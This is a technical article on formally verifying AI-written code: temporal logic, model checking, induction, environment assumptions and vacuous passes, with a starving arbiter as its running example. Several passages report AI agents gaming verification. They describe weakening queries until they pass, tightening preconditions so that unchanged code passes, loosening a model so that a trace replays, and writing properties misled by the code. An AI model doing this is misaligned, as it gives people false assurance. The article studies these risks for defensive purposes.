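# Independence of specifications from implementations in verifying AI-written code

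## What a proof compares: code, property and requirement

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or hardware design does what a formal statement prescribes. The tool that finds or checks the proof is called the verifier. For an ordinary function, the formal statement usually consists of preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which restrict the result. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) credits this form to Hoare's 1969 work. For chips, communication protocols and other systems that run indefinitely, engineers often use temporal logic, which expresses statements about sequences of states.

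Writing such statements takes expert knowledge and, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), often more effort than verifying the code. This is one reason researchers have begun using large language models to write them, including models that also write the code.

### Requirement, implementation and specification

A requirement is what the people who want a program need it to do, usually stated in ordinary language. The implementation is the code or the hardware description. The specification formally states the properties that the verifier must prove about the implementation and the environment assumptions, which are conditions on the inputs that the verifier assumes without proof.

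Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson drew a closely related distinction in a 1997 article, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". In their definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises, a requirement expresses what the customer desires, a specification is a desired property that a programmer can implement directly, and a domain assumption describes how the environment behaves with or without the machine. They keep domain assumptions separate from the specification, although a verifier takes both as input. On this view, requirements concern only the environment, which Zave says in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* "is the only thing".

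A verifier compares the implementation with the specification, and the requirement is not one of its inputs. *Beyond Type-checking*, a 2026 paper on judging machine-written specifications, divides the work into three jobs: turning the requirement into a formal contract, writing code that satisfies the contract, and proving that it does. According to the paper, a checked proof establishes correctness relative to the contract and its assumptions, so assurance that the code does what the user wanted depends on the contract as well as the proof. A compiler can catch syntax and type errors in the contract, but a formula without such errors can still express the wrong relation.

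### An arbiter that starves one client

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several clients may use something they share, such as a memory bus. The one below has two clients. It reads two request signals, r0 and r1, and sets two grant signals, g0 and g1. Every signal is either 0 or 1, and both grants start at 0. At each step the code computes the next grants from the current requests (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

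- next g0 = r0
- next g1 = r1 ∧ ¬r0

The requirement is that the arbiter eventually grants every request and never gives both grants at once.

The code meets the demand about simultaneous grants, because both grants could be 1 only if r0 had been both 1 and 0 at the same earlier step. The code fails the demand about requests, because client 0 always has priority. In the following run, client 1 makes a request at every step, and client 0 does so from step 1 onward.

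| Step | r0 | r1 | g0 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| every later step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Client 1 gets one grant, at step 1, and then starves. The code also has no memory, so a request from client 1 that lasts a single step is lost if client 0 is requesting at the same time.

### Stating the requirement in temporal logic

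Three operators are enough to write the requirement down. G p means that p holds now and at every later step. F p means that p holds now or at some later step. X p means that p holds at the next step. With an arrow for "if … then", the requirement becomes three properties:

- G ¬(g0 ∧ g1): the two grants are never 1 together.
- G(r0 → F g0): whenever client 0 asks, it has a grant then or later.
- G(r1 → F g1): the same for client 1.

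The code satisfies the properties about simultaneous grants and about client 0, but it violates G(r1 → F g1). The run in the table is a counterexample, a behaviour that breaks the property.

Even this short translation involves choices. G(r1 → F g1) lets a single grant answer any number of earlier requests, and it sets no limit on the wait. Only the people who ordered the arbiter can say whether that meets their requirement. Environment assumptions need the same scrutiny. Suppose the specification also assumed G ¬(r0 ∧ r1), meaning that the clients never send requests at the same step. Every request from client 1 would then arrive while r0 is 0, and the unchanged code would satisfy all three properties. The proof would be valid, but client 1 would still starve if the real clients did send requests at the same step.

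Computer scientists sort temporal properties into two main kinds. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to refute it, such as one step with both grants at 1. A liveness property, such as G(r1 → F g1), states that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later. The distinction dates from the beginnings of the field, when Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs and reduced the prevalent notions of correctness to invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality.

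Pnueli's invariance also covers partial correctness, the claim that a sequential program gives a right answer if it gives one at all. A postcondition is therefore a G property of the form G(returned → condition). For an absolute-value function, one such property is G(returned → result ≥ 0). A function that never returns satisfies it trivially, so a liveness property, F returned, is needed to rule that out. Much of the evidence on AI-written specifications concerns preconditions and postconditions, so it bears on safety properties of code that finishes. It is less relevant to starvation, which a postcondition of this form cannot express.

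Starvation also occurs outside toy circuits. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connected the language model Claude to UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, which searches all behaviours of a finite model for one that violates a property. One test case was Fischer's protocol, in which processes use a shared variable and timed delays to decide which of them may enter a critical section. With six processes, UPPAAL confirmed two safety properties: two processes are never in the critical section together, and the system never deadlocks. It refuted the property that every process that requests entry eventually gets in. The first counterexample was uninteresting because the winning process just idled. After the model was changed to force processes to move on, there was still a 15-step counterexample, ending in a loop in which one process requests entry forever. The protocol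 model would have passed a specification with only the safety properties.

### Proofs, tests and what remains on trust

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with an expected one. The arbiter has four possible inputs at each step, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, input sequences of ten steps. Even if a tester tried them all, none of these finite runs would prove starvation. A proof covers every input and every length of run that the specification allows.

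*SWE-Proof* (2026) turned 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs and feature requests, into tasks with formal specifications. These specifications describe what new code must do and are not written in temporal logic. A quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed the tests had counterexamples, meaning cases where the patch departed from the specification. A structured specification in natural language did not fix this, while a correct formal one raised the share of resolved issues from 85% to 95%. The pipeline wrote the formal specifications for tasks with a known correct patch, and the figure of a quarter depends on the quality of those specifications. The pipeline did, however, put each task through mechanical and adversarial checks before admitting it.

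Testing a program that already has a proof is just as informative. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library, and verified it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One main theorem is that decompressing the compressor's output gives back the original data, for any input under one gigabyte. A blogger then removed the theorems and had a Claude agent test the code with generated inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that after 105 million executions, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the archive parser, which no theorem covered, and a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

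The overflow is an example of something that a proof takes on trust. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that reaches down to its C code, list what they take for granted. The list includes:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors
- about 1,200 lines of boot code
- the hardware, and the way the assembly code manages its caches
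- the good behaviour of devices that write to memory directly.

They add the consistency of the logic and the correctness of the prover, and consider both much less likely to cause problems than the rest.

Bugs in provers are probably less likely, but they do occur. The security company Trail of Bits found one in Lean that let it "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. For a slice of a string at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition returned the empty string, while its compiled code returned the whole string. Anything can be proved from that contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was sound. The exploit used a feature that requires the user to trust the compiler as well, and a standard command that lists a proof's axioms reveals its use.

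A team can reduce these assumptions with better engineering, or check them once and reuse the result. But whether the specification matches the requirement is a new question for each program.

### When one system writes both sides

Traditionally, one person reads the requirement and writes the properties, and another person, or the same person at a different time, writes the code. Language models make it easy to produce both from one prompt. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 peer-reviewed articles published between 2022 and April 2026, seven of which use language models to generate formal models for model checking. A formal model here is a simplified description of a system, written in a model checker's input language. The checker examines the model and not the code, so there is also a risk that the model doesn't match the code.

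Several pipelines generate more than one of the things that a proof is meant to compare. Ramani and colleagues have a language model turn a plan in ordinary language into both a state-transition model and a temporal-logic property. Nivon and colleagues generate a business-process diagram and a temporal-logic property from the same description. In *Co-Synthesis of Code and Formal Models Using Large Language Models and Functors*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2024) also generate the code. Their language model uses one problem description to write a C program, a model of it for the NuSMV model checker, and a "functor", a human-auditable map from elements of the code to elements of the model. Newcomb and Ochoa count three articles that generate model and property together. Their two lists of these articles differ in one entry, but both include the papers by Jha and by Nivon.

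Repair loops make the pieces less independent. When the model checker or the compiler reports an error, the pipeline of Jha and colleagues prompts the language model to correct the faulty piece and update the others to match. These updates keep the model faithful to the code, as intended, but they can also spread a misreading of the problem from one piece to the rest, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence that they are correct. Wu and Lee found that GPT-4 could write properties for a UPPAAL model without access to the full requirements. PAT-Agent, by Zuo and colleagues, instead checks the generated model against requirements that the user specifies.

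The review suggests that researchers often do not check what the results mean. In several articles, including Ramani's and Jha's, the evaluation largely stops at whether the output compiles or parses, and Newcomb and Ochoa warn of "false confidence" in systems verified this way. The most recent language model in these articles is GPT-5, so the weaknesses they report may not apply to current models. Better models do not change what the verifier compares, however. Dolog and colleagues, who worked with Claude in 2026 and praise the quality of the models and queries it produced, still caution that a language model can choose the wrong abstraction, state an empty property, or weaken a query until it passes.

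A property can pass in three ways without supporting the requirement, and the arbiter has an example of each.

- A vacuous property holds although some part of it plays no role: G((g0 ∧ g1) → X ¬g0), "if both grants are ever 1, the arbiter withdraws client 0's at the next step", passes because its trigger never occurs.
- A weak property holds of the intended program and also of wrong ones: G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) holds of a fair arbiter, of the starving one, and of one that never grants anything.
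- A misled property passes on wrong code because it states the code's wrong behaviour: G((r0 ∧ r1) → X ¬g1), "when both ask, client 1 gets nothing next", describes the starving arbiter exactly and would fail on an arbiter that takes turns.

Misled properties are the most troublesome of these when one system writes both the code and the property. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), which studied contracts for C functions rather than temporal logic, found that generated specifications that passed on incorrect code had more often been misled by the code than been merely too weak. The property G((r0 ∧ r1) → X ¬g1) agrees with the arbiter's code, so neither a reader comparing the two nor a model checker will find a discrepancy. This raises the question of what a passing proof adds when the same system wrote both.

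## How a model checker proves a temporal property

A model checker passes a property when it has searched for a behaviour that violates the property and found none. The value of that result depends on which behaviours the search covered and on whether the model behaves like the code. The arbiter is small enough for a reader to follow the whole search by hand.

### Truth on an infinite trace

The operators G, F and X belong to linear temporal logic, or LTL. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, where each state fixes the value of every signal. A program that stops can be given an infinite trace by repeating its last state forever. The following rules define when a formula holds at position i of a trace:

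- A signal p holds at i if p is 1 in state sᵢ. The connectives ¬, ∧ and → have their usual meaning at that position.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- F φ holds at i if φ holds at some position j ≥ i.
- G φ holds at i if φ holds at every position j ≥ i.
- φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", holds at i if ψ holds at some j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

"Until" is enough to define F and G, because F φ is the same as true U φ, and G φ is the same as ¬F ¬φ.

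A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0, and a model satisfies a formula if all of its traces do. So a single violating trace refutes a property, and a model can fail both a formula and its negation. The arbiter fails G(r1 → F g1) because client 1 starves in some traces. It also fails the negation, because it grants every request from client 1 in a trace where client 0 makes none.

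In the earlier run where client 1 always requests and client 0 requests from step 1 onward, the only grant to client 1 comes at step 1, so F g1 holds at positions 0 and 1 and fails from position 2 on. Since r1 is still 1 at position 2, r1 → F g1 fails there, and G(r1 → F g1) therefore fails for the whole trace. This reasoning relies on the last row of the run repeating forever. No finite part of the run could show this failure, so a model checker needs a finite way to represent an infinite trace, and it uses a cycle to do so.

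### From a formula to a cycle in a graph

The standard method translates the property into an automaton. The checker negates the property, builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the negation, combines it with the model, and looks for a trace that belongs to both. If there is none, every trace of the model satisfies the property. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) dates the first explicit discussion of the link between LTL and automata on infinite sequences to a 1983 paper.

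The model comes first. The arbiter's four signals have 16 combinations of values, but no run reaches the four in which both grants are 1. That leaves three grant states (no grant, a grant for client 0, a grant for client 1), each with four combinations of requests, or 12 states. The current requests fix the next grants:

| Requests now (r0, r1) | Grants at the next step (g0, g1) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
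| 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The next requests are unconstrained, so every state has four successors.

The checker doesn't need an automaton for G ¬(g0 ∧ g1). It visits the 12 states and finds none with both grants at 1. Every trace is a walk through these states, so the property holds on every trace. A property that requires a condition to be true in every reachable state is called an invariant.

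G(r1 → F g1) takes more work to check because no single state violates it. Its negation is F(r1 ∧ G ¬g1), which means that client 1 makes a request at some step and never has a grant from that step on. The checker turns this negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if some run of the machine visits an accepting state infinitely often. Two states, A and B, are enough. The automaton starts in A, and only B is accepting.

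| From | On reading a state where | To |
|---|---|---|
| A | anything holds | A |
| A | r1 ∧ ¬g1 | B |
| B | ¬g1 | B |

When client 1 makes a request and has no grant, the automaton can stay in A or move to B. Moving to B is a guess that this request will never be granted. B has no move on a state where g1 is 1, so a wrong guess ends the run. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one run that moves to B continues forever. It has to be nondeterministic because no deterministic Büchi automaton can express "from some point on, never again".

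The product of the model and the automaton consists of 24 pairs, each with an arbiter state and an automaton state. One pair leads to another if the arbiter has the corresponding transition and the automaton can make its move on reading the state the arbiter is leaving. An infinite path through this graph is a run of the arbiter together with a run of the automaton on it. Since the graph is finite, a path that visits B infinitely often must return to some pair containing B. The checker therefore looks for an accepting state that is reachable from the start and lies on a cycle, which *Variations on Multi-Core Nested Depth-First Search* (2011) calls an accepting cycle. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) states that verification succeeds if no such cycle exists.

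For the arbiter, the search succeeds almost at once:

1. Start with r0 = r1 = 1, no grants, and the automaton in A.
2. The automaton reads r1 ∧ ¬g1 and moves to B. The arbiter gives its grant to client 0, and both clients keep requesting.
3. In the new pair, the requests and g0 are 1, g1 is 0, and the automaton is in B. If both clients request again, the arbiter's next state is identical, and the automaton reads ¬g1 and stays in B.

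The last pair is its own successor, which makes it an accepting cycle of length one. The counterexample is r0 = r1 = 1 forever.

Other runs also violate the property. Six of the 24 pairs lie on accepting cycles, and in one of the other violating runs, both clients request at step 0 and neither requests again. Client 1 goes unserved in that run because its single request gets lost, not because client 0 keeps requesting. The checker's search order determines which run it reports. An engineer who saw only the lost request might give the arbiter a memory for pending requests but leave the priority rule unchanged, and the checker would then report the starvation the next time it ran.

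Nested depth-first search is a common way to find these cycles. An outer search visits the reachable pairs, and for each accepting pair an inner search looks for a path back to it. The checker can build the product during the search, so it may find a counterexample after exploring only a small part of the graph, but it must explore the whole graph to prove the property. Each additional bit of memory can double the number of states, and this growth, known as state-space explosion, is the main practical obstacle. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes formal models of existing code and checks them. For one module of CometBFT, a consensus engine, the checker generated 1.9 billion states, 393 million of them distinct.

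### Bounded search and induction

Bounded model checking gives up full coverage in return for speed. It determines whether an execution of at most k steps violates the property. The tool makes a copy of every signal for each step from 0 to k and writes one large formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

I describes the initial states, T the transitions and P the invariant. A solver looks for values that make the formula true, and any it finds describe a counterexample. For a liveness property, the tool replaces the last part of the formula with the condition that sₖ has a transition back to an earlier state and that repeating this loop forever violates the property.

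On the arbiter, G(r1 → F g1) passes at k = 0 because the only possible loop is an initial state that is its own successor, which requires that neither client requests anything. At k = 1 the solver finds a counterexample, the run in which both clients request forever. A pass at one depth therefore does not rule out a violation that takes one more step.

A bounded check that passes fully proves an invariant if k is large enough to reach every state. The arbiter can reach all 12 of its states within one step, so k = 1 is enough for G ¬(g0 ∧ g1). For larger systems, engineers rarely know a sufficient depth, or they don't have the time or memory to search that far. If a fault appears only when a ten-bit counter overflows after 1,024 steps, a search to depth 1,000 will miss it.

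Specula applies model checking to real software. Its checker covers every behaviour up to a set depth and then samples long random runs. Of the 200 bugs it found through model checking, 187 came from the exhaustive search, and the median counterexample was nine steps long. These short counterexamples are encouraging for bounded search, but the figures leave out any deeper bugs that the random runs missed.

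The computation needed for full coverage also affects which properties get checked. Cheng, Su and colleagues report that 99.1% of the properties Specula generated were safety properties. To check liveness, Specula mostly looks for deadlocks, and it checks temporal formulas directly only on the few models small enough to explore completely. A deadlock check would not flag the arbiter, because it keeps granting client 0 forever and so never deadlocks.

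The technique called k-induction can get an unlimited guarantee from queries of limited size. To prove an invariant P, the tool asks a solver two questions:

- Base: does P hold in the first k states of every run?
- Step: if k consecutive states satisfy P, does the next state always satisfy it too?

If both answers are yes, P holds at every step of every run. In the step question, the k states may come from anywhere in the state space, including parts that no run reaches. This keeps the query small, but the answer can then be no even when P is true.

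For G ¬(g0 ∧ g1), k = 1 is enough. Both grants start at 0, and their next values are r0 and r1 ∧ ¬r0, which can't both be 1. Suppose the arbiter also had an alarm bit a, initially 0, that records whether both grants were 1 one step earlier, so that next a = g0 ∧ g1. G ¬a is true because the grants are never both 1. But the step question fails at k = 1, because the solver can choose a state with a = 0 and both grants at 1, whose successor has a = 1. At k = 2 that state must also have a predecessor. No state of the arbiter leads to one with both grants at 1, so the proof succeeds.

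A failed step question is therefore not a counterexample. The engineer can raise k or supply a helper property, here G ¬(g0 ∧ g1). For finite models, tools can also apply induction to liveness. They store a copy of an earlier state and treat it as a safety violation if the model returns to that state before the awaited event occurs.

| Method | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
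| Search of the whole product | The property holds on every run of the model | A real run of the model violates the property |
| Bounded model checking to depth k | No run violates an invariant within k steps; for liveness, no violating loop closes within k steps | A real run of the model violates the property |
| k-induction | The invariant holds on every run, however long | If the base fails, a real run violates the property; if the step fails, the question is still open |

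### Assumptions that exclude the failing case

These results hold only under the environment assumptions. If A stands for those assumptions and P for the property, the checker proves A → P, so it searches only for traces that satisfy A and violate P.

The arbiter passes under the assumption G ¬(r0 ∧ r1), which forbids simultaneous requests. This leaves three combinations of requests and reduces the arbiter's reachable states from 12 to nine. The automaton can still move to B when client 1 requests access without having a grant. But client 0 can't be requesting access at that step, so g1 is 1 at the next one. B has no transition for a state where g1 is 1, so the path ends. No accepting cycle remains, so G(r1 → F g1) holds.

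The assumption removed the counterexample because both clients request forever in that trace, which violates the assumption at step 0. The proof is useful if other hardware prevents simultaneous requests, but if the clients are independent devices, it doesn't cover simultaneous requests, the only situation in which an arbiter is needed. If an assumption were so strict that no trace satisfied it, every property would pass vacuously.

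A weaker assumption can make the property hold while still letting the clients compete. One candidate is G F ¬r0, which states that client 0 always pauses its requests again eventually. Conditions that require something to happen infinitely often are called fairness assumptions. This one is not enough by itself, because a one-step request from client 1 can still get lost. The property passes if we add G((r1 ∧ ¬g1) → X r1), which makes client 1 keep requesting until it has a grant. When client 0 next pauses, client 1 has either already been served or is still requesting, and in the latter case it has its grant one step later. A designer could reasonably require the clients to satisfy both assumptions. However, they don't limit how long client 1 waits, because client 0 might pause only once in a million steps.

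Fairness assumptions usually concern the scheduler. Weak fairness states that if an action stays possible from some point on, it eventually happens. Without such an assumption, liveness properties tend to fail for trivial reasons, such as the idling process that gave Dolog and colleagues their first counterexample for Fischer's protocol, but an assumption that is too strong can hide real starvation.

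Outside temporal logic, preconditions on ordinary functions play the role of environment assumptions, and AI agents now adjust them automatically. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, in which language models propose preconditions and postconditions for C functions and a bounded model checker tests them. In one example, a function reads four bytes from an address without checking that they are there. The agent first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. The checker finds a counterexample with fewer than four readable bytes. No caller in the program produces that case, so the agent tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the unchanged function passes.

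To prevent abuse of this step, BMC-Agent accepts a tighter precondition only if the inputs from observed callers imply it, and it then checks the condition at each call. These checks don't cover callers outside the program, which could pass this public function a short buffer and cause an invalid read. Sun and colleagues therefore define "verified clean" as bounded verification relative to the encoded specification, assumptions and abstractions. The abstractions include stubs, which replace called functions and may return anything those functions' postconditions allow.

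An environment model can also be too narrow because its author misunderstood the environment. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examined payment code that Claude models had written for a working restaurant till. Other Claude agents built a formal model of the code and its environment: the payment company's server, the customer, the staff and a list of possible failures. The check covered only safety properties and made no fairness assumptions. It could establish, for instance, whether the system always keeps a record from which a lost charge could be recovered, but not whether the recovery ever happens.

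This audit found seven gaps in failure handling and reproduced three of them in real executions. For five of the seven, the model checker produced a counterexample in a run that added a single kind of failure. The results still depended on what the model included. A model of a single payment attempt could not show problems between two attempts, and Dubray found a further gap after extending it to two. The audit also missed a fault. The payment server emulator returned responses in the format the code expected, but the real server used a different one, so an entire recovery procedure could never run in production. The emulator and the code were based on the same misreading, and only a probe of the payment company's own test system exposed it.

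### Whether the model behaves like the code

The arbiter's two equations are both the code and the model, so the two cannot differ. Hardware checkers often work directly on the design too. For a large program, someone usually has to write a simplified model. A proof about that model applies to the code only if the model includes every behaviour of the code, at the level of detail the property mentions. Extra behaviours in the model lead to false alarms. Missing behaviours are more dangerous, because the checker misses bugs that depend on them and reports that the property holds.

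Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark for how well language models write such models. It uses TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems whose logic includes LTL, and TLC, its most widely used model checker. The eleven systems have between 175 and 5,360 lines of source code. They include a spinlock (a lock that makes threads wait in a loop), which is among the simplest, and the leader election of ZooKeeper, a coordination service, which is the longest. For each one, the task lists the actions that the model must include and the details that it should leave out. The benchmark then gives four scores:

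- Syntax: whether the model parses.
- Runtime: the share of its actions that TLC can execute without errors.
- Conformance: the share of the code's logged actions that the model can reproduce.
- Invariants: the share of prescribed safety and liveness properties that the model satisfies.

The benchmark measures conformance by running an instrumented copy of the real system and checking whether the recorded trace is a possible path through the formal model. Each task supplies templates for the prescribed properties, and a language model only adapts them to the names used in the generated formal model. The invariant score therefore measures how good the formal model is, not whether an AI can write good properties.

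In the original tests, all four language models reached between 80% and 100% conformance on the spinlock. Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log identical across servers, was much harder. When prompted with the source code, three of the four language models failed at syntax. Claude Sonnet 4's formal model satisfied 69.23% of the prescribed properties but reached only 7.69% conformance, which shows that a formal model can satisfy most of its properties while reproducing little of the system's behavior.

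The generated models violated 41.9% of the liveness properties and 8.3% of the safety properties. Cheng, Tang and colleagues found that missing or wrong fairness assumptions were a significant cause of the liveness violations, although errors in the models' logic often stopped the check before fairness mattered.

According to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, by the team behind the benchmark, leading language models now score close to 100% on syntax but average about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Invariant scores range from 16% for the weakest model to 81% for Gemini 3.1.

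The team attributes much of the shortfall to what it calls textbook modelling. When it asked Claude for a model of Etcd's Raft code, the result looked polished and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. A model of ZooKeeper's leader election by Claude Sonnet went wrong in both of the ways that matter for a proof:

- In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one. The generated model kept both, a common pattern in textbooks, and so reached states that ZooKeeper never enters.
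- When a real server receives a message from a later election round, it advances its own round counter and then processes the message. The generated model blocked such messages, and so left out states that occur in every election.

The mistake with the votes can produce counterexamples that no real server would follow, and the one with the messages can hide a real bug in how servers catch up with a new round.

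Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, found the same pattern on the spinlock, using models written in JavaScript and checking only safety properties. Four Claude models each made one attempt. All four results passed the syntax, runtime and invariant checks, but conformance ranged from 21.4% to 89.3%. The lowest-scoring model, written by Claude Haiku 4.5, never left its initial state. It scored above zero only because six of the 28 recorded steps changed nothing, and it satisfied mutual exclusion because no thread ever took the lock.

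The scores also depend on how the test is set up. Claude Fable 5's model failed all 11 recorded lock releases because the replay set only the visible variables, and the release depended on a hidden one. The model did release the lock when run from its initial state. When Dubray asked for a simpler format, a single function that computes the next state, all 40 models of two small systems passed every check, but none of the 20 models of Etcd's Raft did. A low conformance score doesn't always indicate an error, because a model that deliberately merges several steps of the code may fail to match a more detailed log.

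Agents that can run tools and revise their work do much better. Cheng, Su and colleagues applied the SysMoBench scores to five other systems, including MongoDB, and wrote the prescribed properties themselves.

| What wrote the model | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and standard TLA+ tools | 75% | 82% |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
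| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 17% |

These systems differ from the original eleven, so the table can't show progress over the averages of 46% and 41%. But SIGOPS also reports full scores for Specula on the original tasks. The same group developed the benchmark and the tool, so outside replication would be useful.

Specula replays recorded traces to check whether the model allows what the code does, and it model-checks the protocol's properties to find out whether the model allows too much. Both checks are necessary because an agent can make a trace replay successfully just by loosening the model. In a model of the Raft code from the database Kudu, for example, an agent let a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The recorded trace then replayed without errors, but a delayed message could now delete a committed entry. Checking that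 servers never disagree about committed entries exposed the mistake.

A published protocol is sometimes the wrong standard for checking an implementation. MongoDB's replication follows Raft, but an administrator can configure it to report an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory, before they write it to disk. The usual Raft property, that committed entries are in durable storage, does not hold under that setting, so checking it would report a deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found this change in MongoDB's revision history and substituted the weaker property that a server reports an entry as committed only after adding it to its own log.

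Even a conformance score of 100% covers only recorded behaviour. In one SysMoBench run, the traces contained no example of a particular lock operation, so the model's version of it went unchecked. Violations are easier to check, because Specula can try to reproduce them on the real code. Across 48 systems, 47.5% of the violations that reached this stage were real bugs. In another 48.8%, evidence from the system showed that the model or the property was at fault, and Specula revised it. When a property passes, Specula has no behaviour to reproduce. Cheng, Su and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can miss a bug that depends on a remaining difference between the model and the code.

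## Properties that hold vacuously, and how to detect them

A model checker gives the engineer a counterexample when a property fails, but usually provides no run to inspect when it passes. The property may have passed for reasons unrelated to the behaviour it was supposed to describe.

The simplest case is a trigger that never occurs. If client 1 never makes a request, then r1 → F g1 is true at every step, so G(r1 → F g1) holds for any arbiter, even one with its grant wires cut. The part of an implication before the arrow is called the antecedent, and Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the problem's original name, antecedent failure, to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant.

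Three years after that paper, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research lab in Haifa reported that when engineers first run a model checker on a new hardware design, about 20% of its properties typically pass vacuously. In their experience, every such pass revealed a genuine fault, whether in the specification, the environment or the design itself. Later papers often quote the 20% figure. It summarizes one group's experience over several years, with no breakdown by design, and describes first runs, before engineers have cleaned up their properties.

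### When part of a formula has no effect

Beer and colleagues also gave a definition that covers more than missing triggers. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula, so G(r1 → F g1) contains r1, g1, F g1 and r1 → F g1. Let φ[ψ ← ξ] be the result of putting ξ in place of ψ in φ. Then:

- ψ does not affect φ in a model M if M satisfies φ[ψ ← ξ] for every formula ξ.
- M satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and some subformula of φ does not affect φ in M.

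If F g1 ("client 1 eventually has a grant") does not affect the property, an engineer could replace it with "client 1 never has a grant" and the checker would still pass the property.

Applying this definition directly would mean trying infinitely many formulas ξ. Beer and colleagues' method covered only a limited class of formulas, which did not include LTL. Kupferman and Vardi found a general method in 1999. They showed that each occurrence of a subformula needs only one replacement, which is determined by the occurrence's polarity.

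An occurrence is positive if it lies under an even number of negations and negative if it lies under an odd number. Since r1 → F g1 is short for ¬r1 ∨ F g1, r1 is negative and F g1 is positive. Making a positive part true at more steps can only help the formula hold, while doing the same to a negative part can only hinder it. The strictest test is therefore to replace a positive part with false or a negative part with true. If the formula still holds after that replacement, it also holds after any other replacement of the same part.

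The algorithm is then short:

1. Check φ. If it fails, report the counterexample and stop.
2. For each occurrence of a subformula, replace it by false if it is positive and by true if it is negative.
3. Check the new, stronger formula on the same model under the same assumptions. If it passes, the occurrence has no effect and φ is vacuous.

Suppose the arbiter's specification contains the assumption G ¬r1, perhaps because someone left client 1's request input tied to 0 in the test set-up. All three of the arbiter's properties now pass. Since next g1 = r1 ∧ ¬r0, client 1 never has a grant, and the replacements give these results:

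| Property | Replacement | Stronger formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(r1 → F g1) | F g1 by false | G ¬r1 | passes |
| G(r1 → F g1) | r1 by true | G F g1 | fails |
| G(r0 → F g0) | F g0 by false | G ¬r0 | fails |
| G(r0 → F g0) | r0 by true | G F g0 | fails |
| G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) | g0 by true | G ¬g1 | passes |
| G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) | g1 by true | G ¬g0 | fails |

A property is vacuous if even one of its rows passes. For client 1's property, the stronger formula that passes is G ¬r1, which is the assumption itself, so the grant plays no role. The property about simultaneous grants has also become vacuous, because client 1 never has a grant and it therefore makes no difference whether client 0 has one. Only client 0's property still tests something.

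A vacuous pass can also be harmless. The property G((g0 ∧ g1) → X ¬g0) prescribes what happens after a double grant. Replacing X ¬g0 with false gives G ¬(g0 ∧ g1), which passes because the arbiter correctly avoids double grants. The engineer can then replace the longer property with the shorter one. Beer and colleagues, in contrast, found a real problem behind every vacuous pass.

A property that passes non-vacuously can still be a poor one. The property G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) holds vacuously on an arbiter that never grants anything, and the vacuity check detects this. On the starving arbiter, each client can have a grant, so the same property passes non-vacuously even though client 1 starves.

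The misled property G((r0 ∧ r1) → X ¬g1) means that when both clients send requests, client 1 gets no grant in the next step. Replacing r1 with true gives the stronger formula G(r0 → X ¬g1), which the starving arbiter also satisfies, so the check reports that client 1's request has no effect. A person reading that report might well notice the priority rule behind it, but an automatic repair loop might adopt the stronger formula, which passes non-vacuously and extends the same mistake to every request from client 0.

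### A run that shows the property at work

When a stronger formula fails, the counterexample is also useful. The model satisfies φ on every run, so the counterexample is a run on which φ holds and the replaced part makes a difference. Kupferman and Vardi call a run that satisfies a property non-vacuously an "interesting witness". An engineer can examine it after a pass, much as they would examine a counterexample after a failure.

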